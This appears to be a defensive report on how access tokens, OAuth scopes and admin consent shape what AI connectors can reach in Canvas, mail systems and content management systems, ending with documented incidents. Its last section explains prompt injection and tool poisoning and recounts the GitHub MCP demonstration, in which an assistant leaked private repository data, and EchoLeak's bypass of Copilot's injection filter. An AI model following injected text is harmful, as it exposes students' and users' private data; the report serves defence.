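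BYU-Idaho is the only one of the four whose policy limits what a token can do as well as who gets one. Student tokens are read-only, so students can connect a calendar or a to-do list, but an AI tool with a student's token can't submit an assignment. The rule doesn't cover employees, so a lecturer's token can probably still be used to change grades.

Florida asks the instructor of a course to approve a teaching assistant's token for use in that course, which gives someone who knows the class a say. But the approval alone doesn't limit the token to that course. If the assistant also helps with two others, an ordinary personal token will give access to all three. Case Western's "stated use" has the same weakness, because a person checks the purpose on the form but Canvas doesn't check it when the token is used.

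The universities disagree most about whether students may have tokens. Case Western's sponsor rule allows for a student who needs Canvas data for a programming project. UW-Madison lets students request a token, which an administrator creates. Florida and Ohio State don't give students tokens, although a student's token usually exposes far fewer people's data than a lecturer's.

Time limits help with forgotten tokens, such as one a lecturer pasted into a trial product last year. They protect much less against a tool that copies data, since it can read a class's records within minutes of getting the token.

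### The open-source Canvas server

The open-source server that the lecturer could install in Claude's desktop application depends on a personal token. The 88 tools that *Canvas MCP Server* on PyPI listed in May 2026, fewer than the server has now, fall into several groups:

- Student tools read the token owner's own deadlines, grades and to-do list.
- Educator tools list submissions, grade many students at once, send messages, change due dates and delete modules.
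- Tools for course designers check a course's structure and accessibility.
- Developer tools let the model write a short program and run it on the user's computer.

The server can limit its tools to those for one role. This makes a model less likely to call a grading tool by mistake, but the token keeps all of the lecturer's rights, so anyone who stole it could bypass the server and send requests directly to Canvas. Another safeguard stops the model from deleting more than 25 announcements at a time, but the limit is an input to the tool, so the model can raise it.

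The server also has a setting that replaces students' names with codes such as `Student_` followed by eight characters, and masks their email addresses, before the data reaches the model. A separate tool lets the lecturer match the codes to real students on their own computer. The project calls this anonymization, but *pseudonymization* is more accurate, because the lecturer can reverse it.

Under this setting, the model could identify the 23 missing essays without access to the students' identities. But the mailbox connector couldn't send reminders to masked addresses, so the lecturer would have to send them through Canvas or look up the addresses separately.

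Running code locally can also keep records out of the model. In the project's own example, grading 90 submissions through ordinary tool calls puts about 1.35 million tokens into the model's context (here, "tokens" are small pieces of text, not credentials). A local program cuts this to about 3,500. The project advertises this as a cost saving, but it also matters for privacy. A program could go through all 180 rows on the lecturer's computer and give the model only the 23 rows needed. However, the lecturer has to trust code that a model has just written.

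Canvas MCP's website, *AI-Powered Canvas LMS Integration*, labelled the project's hosted version "Recommended" and put a warning to educators about it further down, where it was easy to miss. That version, now shut down, sent the user's Canvas token to the project's server with every request. The project said it never stored these tokens, but a lecturer who followed the label still sent a credential for all their courses through a stranger's server.

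### Instructure's own agent

With Instructure's IgniteAI Agent, the lecturer works inside Canvas and doesn't need to paste a token. Instructure's *Why You'll Love IgniteAI Agent* tells customers that the Agent "can do anything you can do in Canvas". Its access is therefore about as broad as a personal token's, although the university has a contract with the company that runs it.

The Agent could probably do the lecturer's whole task. Instructure's *Announcing IgniteAI Agent Availability for Admins* lists finding students, tracking submissions, and drafting and sending messages among the Agent's abilities. Because the reminder would go out through Canvas, the lecturer wouldn't need to connect a mailbox. The students' records would still leave the learning platform and go to the Claude model behind the Agent.

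Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes (2026-01-17)* (2026) describes a preview of the Agent for administrators only, with the permission to use it off by default. Instructors in the United States could use the Agent from March if their institution enabled it, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes (2026-03-11)* (2026). They could turn off its button in their own settings. Later that month, Instructure turned the administrators' permission on by default, but the Agent stayed off until an institution enabled it.

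A university can make the Agent available to everyone, one role or individuals. Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Now Available for EMEA and ANZ Customers* suggests creating a special role for a small group of teachers, which would suit a trial. These controls determine who can use the Agent. Because the Agent's rights follow the lecturer's, they are less help to a university that wants to give every lecturer an Agent that can list submissions but can't delete a module.

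The remaining safeguard is the user's approval. Instructure says that the Agent acts only when prompted and "checks in at key points", but doesn't specify there which actions trigger a check-in. A preview of a message to 23 students would tell the lecturer much more than a general question about whether to continue.

Some of the Agent's limits at launch reduced the damage it could do. It couldn't read uploaded files or carry out complex work across many courses in one request. Instructure soon began to relax the second limit. Its *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes (2026-03-02)* (2026) lists a new ability to post announcements to several courses from a single prompt.

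It is less clear whether the Agent can enter or change grades. Instructure's launch list included tracking grades but not entering them, and the company sells its AI grading help as a separate feature. Yet a lecturer can enter grades in Canvas, so "anything you can do" would seem to include that. A university that wants to keep the Agent from changing grades should test whether it can before switching it on.

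The newsletter On EdTech contrasts the Agent with single-purpose AI tools, such as one that only writes marking guides, and describes the broader approach as central to Instructure's strategy. A general assistant needs wider permissions than a single-purpose tool, which can work with access to a few operations, because users might ask it for anything.

### Moodle and Brightspace

Moodle, an open-source learning platform, also lets administrators choose individual operations by creating a *service*, a list of the functions that an outside program may call. According to MoocLMS's *Web services*, a copy of Moodle's documentation, the administrator can also restrict the service to named users or to users with a particular permission. A service for the lecturer's reminder could include the functions that read the class list and submissions but omit the one that updates grades.

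Moodle's default for creating tokens is stricter than the one Canvas had for years. According to the documentation for version 3.7, an older release, only managers can create them, so a lecturer would have to ask for one.

What a service can do depends on which functions an administrator adds to it. The online course company edX tells institutions to set up one service with functions that read the list of enrolled users, update grades and delete courses. edX may need all of these for its integration, but an administrator who copied the list for a reminder tool would give that tool far more access than it needs. edX also has the administrator authorize one account for the service, which can be an account created for the purpose. The university could avoid giving the service access to every course by giving that account rights only in HIST-210.

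Brightspace, made by D2L, uses OAuth scopes with three parts: a group, a resource and an action. For example, `users:userdata:read` allows a program to read user data but not change it. Wildcards make a scope much broader, as in `core:*:*`. These scopes are coarser than those in Canvas, which has one scope per operation, but an administrator can read a short list of them more easily than a hundred web addresses. They don't name a course either, so the user's role has to limit which courses the program can reach.

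### Should lecturers have this access?

Texas A&M allows tokens for course staff who use them to manage teaching, but not for students or software development. Its *Usage Guidelines, Request Policy, and Review Process* lists extra functions and efficiency as benefits. Lecturers already have the right to see their students' records, and they need to use them. A lecturer with 180 students may not have time to check every deadline by hand, and a student who forgot an essay is better off with a reminder. Instructure has acknowledged that some institutions want teaching staff to have API access, and that some rely on personal tokens for tools they keep running for years.

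A ban can also make things worse, because a lecturer who can't connect an assistant may download the gradebook as a spreadsheet and upload it to a chatbot. The spreadsheet has no expiry date, and the university can't revoke it. This is a good reason to offer lecturers an approved connection, but not to leave unrestricted tokens available, because those let a tool collect the same data repeatedly and change it.

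The main argument against access is that a lecturer's right to read students' work in Canvas doesn't include a right to share it with any company that offers a useful tool. A personal token makes that sharing easy to do without anyone else knowing. The benefit can also be small. Canvas's gradebook can already message students who haven't submitted an assignment, so a basic reminder doesn't need AI. An assistant is more useful when the task depends on something outside the gradebook, such as extensions the lecturer agreed by email.

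For those tasks, a developer key with the three read scopes is better than a ban or a personal token. An administrator needs some time to set it up, and a stolen token would still expose every class the lecturer teaches. But neither a thief nor a model acting in error could use the token to change a grade, delete a module or write to students in the lecturer's name.

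## What a token opens in a mailbox or a content management system

Once the assistant has the 23 names from Canvas, it still has to email the students. A Canvas administrator can choose from hundreds of separate operations when setting up a connector's access, but mail systems offer only a few levels, and most that allow reading cover the whole mailbox. In a content management system, the main danger is write access, because a connector that can edit a website can also publish personal data on it.

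### The levels of mail access

Other programs reach Outlook mail, Teams messages and SharePoint files through an interface called Microsoft Graph. Gmail has its own interface. The table compares Microsoft's and Google's mail permissions.

| Level | Microsoft Graph | Gmail | What an agent could do with the lecturer's mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic read | `Mail.ReadBasic` | `gmail.metadata` | See senders, recipients, dates and subject lines, but not the text |
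| Full read | `Mail.Read` | `gmail.readonly` | Read every message and attachment |
| Send | `Mail.Send` | `gmail.send` | Write to anyone in the lecturer's name without reading the mailbox |
| Draft | No separate permission; needs `Mail.ReadWrite` | `gmail.compose`, which also allows sending | Prepare the reminder |
| Read and change | `Mail.ReadWrite`, which does not allow sending | `gmail.modify`, which also allows sending | Read, draft, move and delete messages |
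| Full access | `Mail.ReadWrite` plus `Mail.Send` | Gmail's full-access scope | All of the above; in Gmail, also delete messages permanently without using the trash |

Permission to send email doesn't include permission to read it. `Mail.Send` or `gmail.send` would be enough for the basic reminder, because the assistant could take the addresses from Canvas and send the message without access to anything students have written to the lecturer. But if the lecturer had agreed to some extensions by email, the assistant would also need to read those messages, and the permission to do that would let it read every other message in the mailbox.

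Basic read access reveals more than its name suggests, because a subject line such as "Sick note for Essay 2" discloses a health problem even if the agent never sees the message body.

A connector with permission to change mailbox settings could also pass students' mail to someone else, unless its tools or the university's mail system prevent forwarding. Microsoft's description of the permission, `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite`, can be misleading because it says that the permission does not include sending mail. Anthropic lists this permission as the one Claude needs to create inbox rules, and Outlook rules can forward incoming messages.

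### What a mail permission can't express

If the lecturer wants the assistant to read only extension requests that students in HIST-210 have sent since the essay was set, neither system has a permission that limits it to those messages. Graph permissions follow the pattern `{resource}.{operation}.{constraint}`, and the only constraint on the delegated mail permissions is `Shared`, which adds mailboxes that others have shared with the user. No constraint limits access by sender, folder, date or purpose. Despite its singular name, `MailboxFolder.Read` lets an app read the mailbox's folders in general, not just one.

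Search filters can narrow what a connector retrieves. According to OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT*, the email app can search by sender, subject and date. But a filter applies only to the request that includes it, and the next request can use a different filter or none. Enprivacy's *Gmail (OAuth flow)*, a software company's setup guide, describes `gmail.readonly` as the narrowest scope that allows reading full messages. It says that the scope covers the whole mailbox and that the company limits its own queries. Customers have to trust the company's code to apply those limits.

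Google comes closest to limiting access to particular occasions. Some of its scopes let an add-on, a small program that runs inside Gmail, read messages only while the user is interacting with the add-on. For example, a lecturer could open a student's email and ask an add-on to summarise it. These scopes don't suit an assistant that runs outside Gmail and has to search for messages by itself.

### Why a mailbox is hard to divide

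Canvas stores submissions by course and assignment, so a permission could be limited to one or the other. A lecturer's mailbox has no comparable structure. The same inbox may hold a message from a student whose depression has kept them from writing, another student's reply to an accusation of plagiarism, and a colleague's confidential reference for a third. A single thread can begin with a question about an essay and end with a disclosure about a parent's illness.

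Even a well-chosen search for messages about extensions will retrieve the reasons students gave for needing them. The assistant needs only a yes or no for each student, but it also receives the medical details in those messages.

Other people wrote most of this material for the lecturer to read. Their rights in it are separate from the lecturer's permission to open it. Anyone with the lecturer's address can also get text to the model by sending an email, which is how the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot worked.

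Some organisations mark confidential messages with *sensitivity labels*, and a connector can exclude messages with certain labels. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists this control for Outlook in Enterprise workspaces where it is enabled, but not for Edu, the plan for universities. Anthropic has a similar control for a version of its Microsoft 365 connector that runs on the user's computer. Anthropic says that Claude can still see the subject and sender of a blocked email in search results, and can read an unlabelled reply that quotes the blocked text.

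Labels also depend on people applying them and on software enforcing them, and Copilot for a time failed to enforce them. A student who writes about a panic attack is unlikely to add a label, so the messages that most need protection may not have one.

### Delegated and application permission

Most Graph mail permissions come in two forms with the same name. A *delegated permission* lets a connector act for the signed-in user, within that user's own rights. An *application permission* lets the connector act as itself, with no user signed in.

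According to Microsoft, an app that has `Files.Read.All` as a delegated permission can read every file that its user can already open. An app that has it as an application permission can read any file in the organisation.

The delegated `Mail.Read` permission gives a tool access to the lecturer's mailbox, while the application permission of the same name gives it access to every mailbox in the university. The application version of `Mail.Send` lets a tool send mail as any user, so a reminder tool could write to students as the head of the university.

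Claude's Microsoft 365 connector uses only delegated permissions, and ChatGPT's Outlook apps work through each user's own Microsoft account. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (2026) says the Claude connector's list of permissions seems "terribly extensive" at first glance, but notes that they are all delegated. This limit is important because it prevents a lecturer's assistant from reading a colleague's private mail. How much it protects depends on who signs in. A dean's mailbox holds far more about other people than a new lecturer's does, and the security blog ad-cloud-sec warns that an assistant used by someone with an administrative role inherits that role's wide reach, especially in SharePoint.

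Nobody is signed in when a nightly agent runs, so an application permission is attractive to its developer. When Microsoft's Exchange team introduced a narrower alternative, Microsoft acknowledged that organisation-wide grants lead to "over-privileged applications".

The alternative lets an administrator confine an application to named mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* describes the procedure. The administrator registers the application in Exchange, defines a group of mailboxes, and assigns the application a role that works only for that group. For the nightly reminder, the last two steps might look like this, with invented names:

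```powershell
New-ManagementScope -Name "Essay reminders" `
  -RecipientRestrictionFilter "CustomAttribute1 -eq 'essay-reminders'"

New-ManagementRoleAssignment -App <application ID> `
  -Role "Application Mail.Send" -CustomResourceScope "Essay reminders"
```

The application can now send mail only from mailboxes that the university has marked `essay-reminders`. The university could create a mailbox for these reminders and mark only that one, so that the agent never has access to a lecturer's own mail.

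An administrator can easily get this wrong, because the new role adds to any access the application already has. If someone earlier approved `Mail.Send` for the whole organisation in Microsoft Entra, the system that manages accounts and permissions, the application can still send as anyone until the administrator removes that approval. Exchange's command for testing an application's access ignores permissions granted in Entra, so it could report that a mailbox is out of reach when the application can still use it. Changes take between 30 minutes and two hours to apply.

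Limiting an application to certain mailboxes doesn't limit what it can read within them. An agent with `Mail.Read` for the lecturer's mailbox can read all of it, including the confidential references.

Google's closest counterpart to an application permission is *domain-wide delegation*, which lets a service account (an account that belongs to software) act for users across an organisation. Enprivacy avoids it because it would authorise access to every mailbox. Anthropic's setup instructions for Claude Tag require it when an organisation connects Claude to Gmail or Drive through a service account. Anthropic tells the administrator to list every scope the connector will use, so the university can at least leave out permission to send email.

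### What administrator consent does

A connector can't use a permission until someone consents to it. Microsoft's reference lists the delegated mail permissions as ones users can approve themselves, but Microsoft has since tightened its default policy. *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) announced that from late 2025, an administrator would have to approve third-party apps that access mail or Teams content.

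Microsoft had already made a similar change for files and sites. According to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions*, the mail and Teams change covers 20 permissions. Microsoft later extended the policy to contacts and tasks, with an exemption for listed mail programs. At a university with the default policy, a lecturer can no longer connect a new AI tool to their work mailbox without an administrator's approval. A university with its own consent policy may still let lecturers do this themselves. Approvals that users gave before the change remain valid.

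When an administrator consents to delegated permissions for the whole organisation, they decide for everyone which permissions the connector can use. The connector still can't access a lecturer's mail until that lecturer signs in.

Microsoft's consent page has no checkbox for each permission, so the administrator has to accept or reject the whole list. For Claude's remote connector, the list includes permission to read, change and send mail. A university that wants Claude only to read mail has to accept everything and then revoke the write permissions one by one. OpenAI lets administrators shorten the list before Microsoft's page appears. For example, they can remove `Mail.Send` if they disable every ChatGPT action that needs it. But OpenAI's list may also include permissions for "upcoming" actions, so an administrator can approve access for something ChatGPT can't yet do.

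Anthropic warns that Entra issues tokens with every scope the organisation has already approved for the app, even if the app now requests fewer. An administrator who deletes `Mail.Send` from the connector's configuration must therefore also revoke it in Entra to keep it out of new tokens.

Administrators can give write access to particular people. Anthropic's instructions for the remote connector explain how to approve reading for everyone and then approve sending for each user who needs it. The university can't approve sending for a group, so it has to maintain the list person by person or write a script. If an administrator responds to a user's permission error by clicking the button that grants consent for the organisation, this approves the write permissions for every user and undoes the individual restrictions.

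In Google Workspace, the administrator decides which outside apps users may connect. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* tells administrators whose settings block Claude to mark it as "Trusted", which lets an app request any Google scope. Administrators can instead restrict an app to specific scopes in Google's console, which is safer if the university wants Claude to read mail but not send it.

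### Drafting and sending

The lecturer can notice and fix mistakes in a draft, but can't reliably recall a sent message. The assistant may have included a student whose extension runs until Friday, or put all 23 addresses in the "To" field, which would show each late student the names of the other 22.

Microsoft's permissions can separate drafting from sending. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP* describes a server that has `Mail.ReadWrite` but not `Mail.Send`. The server can put the reminder in the drafts folder, but the lecturer has to open Outlook and send it. Even if an attacker's email caused the model to try to send a message, Graph would refuse the request. The model couldn't get round this unless it had another permission that allowed forwarding.

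However, Microsoft has no permission for drafts alone, so a connector that can save a draft can also read and delete everything else in the mailbox. `Mail.Send` gives no access to messages in the mailbox, but it lets the assistant send a message without a final check. For a plain reminder, the lecturer may do better to grant neither permission and paste the text from the chat into a new message.

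Gmail has no draft-only scope. Both `gmail.compose` and `gmail.modify` include sending, so the connector has to enforce any limit to drafts. A lecturer who approves Claude's Gmail connector therefore sees permission to send email on Google's approval page, even if the university has blocked Claude's sending tools.

Connectors that can send mail usually rely on the user's approval instead. By default, Claude asks before sending, and the user can check the recipients and text. But requiring approval is a weaker safeguard than withholding permission to send, because someone can switch approval off. In Claude's "Automatically approve" mode, the Microsoft 365 connector can send a message without asking unless an automated check flags it, and Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions. A lecturer who has approved twenty harmless messages may also read the next one less carefully.

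### What the mail connectors request, and what administrators can switch off

The main connectors quickly gained the ability to send mail. Anthropic's Gmail connector was still read-only in spring 2026, but TechRadar reported in August that Claude could now send from Gmail, and that the announcement had worried many users. According to Anthropic, the consent page for desktop deployments of its Microsoft 365 connector listed only read permissions in July. The page now also lists permissions to send mail, change calendars, edit files and post in Teams.

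Under Microsoft's consent system, a university that approved the connector before Anthropic added write permissions keeps read-only access until an administrator approves the new permissions.

| Connector | Mail access it requests or offers | Sending | How an administrator can stop sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Microsoft 365 | Read the user's own and shared mailboxes; change and send the user's own mail | An administrator must enable it; Claude then asks each time by default | Block the sending tools in Claude; revoke `Mail.Send` in Entra |
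| ChatGPT for Outlook | Read, change and send mail in the user's own and shared mailboxes | An administrator must enable the action | Disable the action in ChatGPT; revoke `Mail.Send` and `Mail.Send.Shared` in Entra |
| Claude for Gmail | Read, draft, send and forward | Claude asks each time by default | Block the sending tools in Claude |

Shared mailboxes need particular care because a department may use one for applications or student complaints, and every staff member with access can reach it through their own connector. Claude can only read shared mailboxes, but ChatGPT can also move messages in them and send mail from them if the user's rights and the workspace's settings allow it.

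An administrator can control a connector through the assistant's settings and through its permissions in Entra. In Claude, an organisation's owner can set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Anthropic gives the example of letting Claude search and summarise email but not send it. ChatGPT administrators can enable read and write actions separately and decide whether new actions start enabled. These settings control what the assistant does but don't change the permissions in Entra, so the connector's token can still include `Mail.Send`.

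Revoking the permission in Entra is stronger because Microsoft then refuses the request, whatever the assistant's settings are. Anthropic's guide says that revoking `Mail.Read` blocks email access, but Microsoft defines `Mail.ReadWrite` as including read access too. An administrator who wants to block email access should therefore revoke both, along with `Mail.Read.Shared`.

In organisations that used Claude's Microsoft 365 connector before it gained write tools, Anthropic blocks some of those tools until at least 9 December 2026. After that, any of these tools that an administrator hasn't set will change to "Needs approval", unless the administrator has blocked the whole connector. If the university has approved `Mail.Send` in Entra, lecturers will then be able to send mail through Claude even though nobody at the university turned the tool on. To prevent this, an administrator needs to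 block the sending tool explicitly.

Staff guidance can fall behind these changes. A staff guide from California State University, Chico, *Connect Microsoft 365 Apps (Outlook, Teams, SharePoint) to ChatGPT*, says that connected apps are read-only and can't send emails. That may be accurate for the university's settings, but it isn't true of ChatGPT's Outlook app in general. It would also stop being true at the university if an administrator enabled a write action.

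Anthropic has also built limits into the Microsoft 365 connector's write tools. Claude can't send attachments, which prevents it from emailing a gradebook by mistake, and it can send only a limited number of messages. Each email has a header identifying it as agent-initiated. Most mail programs hide such headers, so a student who receives the reminder probably won't know that Claude sent it.

Microsoft has begun to set separate rules for agents with their own identity in Entra. The rules block some powerful permissions, such as control over all user accounts, even if an administrator tries to approve them. The list of blocked permissions that Microsoft published in January 2026 included `Calendars.Read` and `Sites.Read.All` but no mail permission. The rules still allow delegated `Mail.Read`, which Microsoft considers limited because it covers one user's data. The risk to the organisation's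 security is limited, but one lecturer's mailbox can contain sensitive information about hundreds of students.

### SharePoint, WordPress and Drupal

A content management system stores pages and files and controls who can edit or publish them. Universities often use SharePoint for internal documents and WordPress or Drupal for public websites. Suppose the lecturer also asks the assistant to put a notice about the essay deadline on the course website. The list of missing students is still in the conversation, so the model could include their names in the notice.

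Graph permissions can limit an app to selected SharePoint sites, lists or individual list items. Consent alone doesn't let the app read anything until an administrator specifies the sites, lists or items in SharePoint and chooses what the app may do with them. The lecturer's assistant could have access to only the HIST-210 site.

The main AI connectors don't use this option. Claude requests `Sites.Read.All`, and Anthropic says it can't support selected sites because the search it uses covers the whole organisation. ChatGPT's SharePoint app also needs broad read access, according to OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT*. Both connectors reach only what the lecturer can already access, but that can be more than anyone intended. For example, the lecturer may never have come across a spreadsheet of disability adjustments that a colleague shared with all staff by mistake, but an assistant's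 search could find it in seconds.

OpenAI lets administrators allow or block particular SharePoint sites within ChatGPT, which could keep the assistant out of a student welfare site. However, only OpenAI's software applies this limit, and the token still works for every site the lecturer can open.

WordPress controls access through user roles. An outside program can sign in with an *application password*, which a user creates in their profile and can revoke without changing their main password. The application password has no scopes or expiry date, and it gives the program every permission the user's role has. A connector with an editor's application password can change or delete any page on the site, and one with an administrator's can also create new users.

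WordPress 6.9, released in December 2025, added a way to describe individual operations, which it calls *abilities*. Each ability defines its inputs and checks whether the user may run it. The MCP Adapter, a separate component, can offer abilities to an AI assistant as tools. A university could therefore create one ability that saves a course notice as a draft and offer nothing else through MCP. But if the connector signs in with an application password, that password also works with WordPress's ordinary API. A thief who stole it could bypass the abilities and do anything the account's role allows, as with a stolen Canvas token. The university therefore needs to give the connector's account a narrow role as well as limiting the abilities it offers.

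Drupal divides permissions more finely. An administrator can let a role create course notices but not edit staff profiles, and can grant permission to edit one's own pages separately from permission to edit other people's. Drupal's standard web API is read-only until an administrator allows writes. Contributed modules add OAuth and MCP support, so how closely a token's access matches these permissions depends on which modules a university installs and how it configures them.

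| System | What the connector's access usually follows | A narrower option | How to keep new content unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharePoint | The signed-in user's rights across all sites | Selected sites, lists or items | Require approval in the document library |
| WordPress | The role of the user who created the application password | A separate account with a limited role | Use the contributor role |
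| Drupal | The permissions of the user's roles | Permissions for each type of content | Allow the role to create drafts but not publish them |

### How draft-only rights prevent publication

An assistant using an editor's account can immediately publish a notice that names the 23 students. The lecturer can delete it a few minutes later, but by then search engines may have copied it and WordPress may have emailed it to subscribers.

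If the assistant has the contributor role in WordPress, it can write the notice, but WordPress rejects any request it makes to publish it. Someone with publishing rights has to open the draft first and can remove the names. This restriction holds even when the model has misunderstood the task or followed an attacker's instruction, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

The contributor role also can't upload files, which prevents a less obvious leak. WordPress normally gives an uploaded file a public address, even if the page that links to it is still a draft. An assistant with the higher author role could upload a class list for a draft notice and make the list available to anyone who found or guessed the address.

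The role covers posts, such as news items, but not the permanent pages that make up most of a university website. For those, an administrator would need to create a custom role that can edit pages without publishing them. Changes to live pages are even harder to hold for review, because WordPress normally publishes an edit as soon as someone saves it. Drupal handles this better because its moderation module can keep the current page online while an editor reviews the new version. A connector can then propose a change to a live page without making it public.

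An assistant can also expose a document without publishing a page. Claude's Microsoft 365 connector can move files, and a file moved to another SharePoint folder usually takes on that folder's sharing settings. In Google Drive, Claude can share files directly, though it asks for approval by default. A university that restricts its website connector to drafts should also block the tools that move and share files, or at least require approval for each use.

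## Documented incidents and the permissions behind them

An assistant sometimes follows instructions that its user never gave, so it is useful to withhold the right to send or publish. *Prompt injection* is text placed in material a model reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. Two of the six incidents below were researchers' demonstrations of prompt injection, two were attacks that didn't depend on misleading a model, and two were accidental software faults.

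### How prompt injection redirects access

A language model receives the lecturer's request, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the results of every tool call as one run of text. Applications mark which part is which, and developers train models to give the user's request priority over anything in a tool result. But this training is not fully reliable, and a model may still treat a sentence in an email as part of its task.

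Suppose the lecturer asks the assistant to check the mailbox for agreed extensions before it writes to the 23 students. One of the dozen messages the search returns contains instructions aimed at the assistant. If the model follows them, its next tool call uses the lecturer's token. The mail system carries out the request because the token is valid and covers the operation, so the message's sender needs no password or token.

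The lecturer approved mailbox access to find extensions, but neither the token nor the tool call includes that purpose, so the assistant can use the same access to follow whatever instructions the injected text contains. This makes the assistant a confused deputy, like the MCP server that an attacker could exploit through a saved approval, but here the attacker needs only ordinary language.

A student's essay, a discussion post or a comment on a shared document can carry injected text into the model's context, as can an email. An attacker who writes a server can also put injected text in its tool descriptions, which researchers call *tool poisoning*.

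The software developer Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that, like the lecturer's task, combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

| Part | Where it comes from in the lecturer's task | What the lecturer loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Submission records and the mailbox | The assistant can't find out who hasn't handed in the essay |
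| Untrusted text | Emails, essays and posts that other people wrote | The assistant can't check for extensions agreed by email |
| A way to send data out | The mailbox's sending tool | The lecturer has to send the reminder |

Taking away any one of these stops the theft. If the assistant has no private data, an attacker has nothing to steal. If it never reads outside text, the attacker can't reach the model. If it can't send data out, the data stays in the lecturer's chat. Removing the sending tool would interfere least with this task.

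It can be hard to tell whether data has a way out, though. Any tool that writes to a place other people can read provides one, and so does a link, because a web address can contain data. The combination can also arise without anyone having approved it. A university might assess a Canvas connector that can't send email and a mailbox connector that can't see Canvas, and find each acceptable, but a lecturer who uses both in one conversation combines their permissions.

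The trifecta describes data theft, but an attacker who wants to change data doesn't need a way to send it out. A student could try to change a grade by putting injected text in an essay, and would need only an assistant that read the essay and had permission to enter grades.

### Untrusted text and broad access

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration on GitHub, a site where developers keep code in projects called repositories. The researchers used GitHub's official MCP server to connect Claude's desktop application to an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game. Anyone can file a bug report on a public repository, so the researchers filed one containing injected text. They then asked the assistant, running on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open bug reports.

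The assistant read the report, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a proposed change to the public game, where anyone could see it. The information included the names of private projects and the account owner's salary and plan to move to South America. The researchers had set up the repositories for the demonstration, so there were no victims.

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the demonstration used no bug in the server. The assistant could read the private repositories because the server worked with the user's own account. For the same reason, Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by changing the server. Claude's application did ask for approval of each tool call by default, but according to Invariant Labs many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

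Invariant Labs recommended limiting an agent to the repositories it needs. It also proposed limiting the agent to one repository per session. The company has an interest in this second rule because its own security product can enforce it, but the rule does help someone who works on private and public code at different times. To read bug reports on one public game, the assistant needed only a token limited to that game's repository, and with that token it would have had no private data to leak.

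GitHub (2025) later added a check for secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in tool calls involving public repositories. This helps against credential theft, but it probably would not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because personal details such as a salary or a plan to move abroad don't resemble credentials.

Claude 4 Opus was new in May 2025, and later models may follow injected text less often, but a better model would not narrow the account's permissions. A Canvas discussion board carries a similar risk because any student in HIST-210 can post there and the lecturer's token also gives access to the lecturer's other courses.

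The EchoLeak vulnerability affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which organisations were already using every day. Copilot answers questions by searching the user's mail and files and adding relevant passages to the model's context. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how a single crafted email could cause data to leave the organisation, even if the attacker had no account there and the recipient clicked nothing.

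EchoLeak relied on Copilot's ordinary access to whatever the user could open. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could have taken any data in Copilot's context. The exploit got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and a separate control that removes links. Willison says attacks of this type hide the stolen data in a link's address and had already appeared in a dozen products. Data could therefore have left through a link even if an administrator had withdrawn Copilot's permission to send email.

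Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it affected a real product, not because it had known victims. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. Security researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and told Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings in June. Customers didn't have to install anything. Because they didn't know about the flaw during the four months before the fix, their only protection was limiting what Copilot could find.

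### Faults in the server

A connector can expose data even if nobody tries to mislead the model. On 4 June 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, found a bug in its own MCP server. UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's disclosure that the bug could have exposed information to "other Asana MCP users", including users in other organisations. Asana said no outside attack was involved.

Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) lists the data at risk as task and project details, team information, comments and uploaded files. The exposure was limited to what the MCP user had permission to see, so a connection made by someone with access to one project put less data at risk than one made by someone who could see the whole company's work.

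Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025) gives Asana's total as more than 130,000 companies, so the share was under 1%. But each customer is an organisation, so the number of people whose names or comments were at risk could be much higher. Asana took the server offline and corrected the code. On 16 June, twelve days after finding the bug, it notified customers who had used the server. Security advisers suggested that these customers review their Asana logs.

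A university that uses a hosted MCP server depends on the operator in the same way. The server may hold valid tokens for many institutions at once, and its code has to keep each institution's data separate on every call. Neither the lecturer nor the administrator can check from outside whether it does.

Postmark is a service that companies use to send emails such as receipts and password resets. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that an MCP server called `postmark-mcp`, on the public software index npm, was sending a copy of every outgoing email to an outside address. Its developer had taken code from Postmark's genuine server, published it on npm under the same name, and later deliberately inserted one line that added a hidden recipient to each email.

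Postmark confirmed that the package was an impostor and said it had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident. OSV's *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, also identifies version 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. The server had permission to send email, which required access to the text and recipients of each message. The attacker therefore got the content of outgoing mail without breaking into a mailbox.

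Nobody knows how many people this affected. Koi guessed about 300 organisations, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that a fifth were in active use. Paubox counts 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm. Downloads include automated copies, so the number of users may have been far smaller than Koi's estimate.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. The 15 clean versions that Koi stresses as having built trust in the developer therefore all came out within about two days. A user who checked only the version number would have taken the new package for a well-maintained tool.

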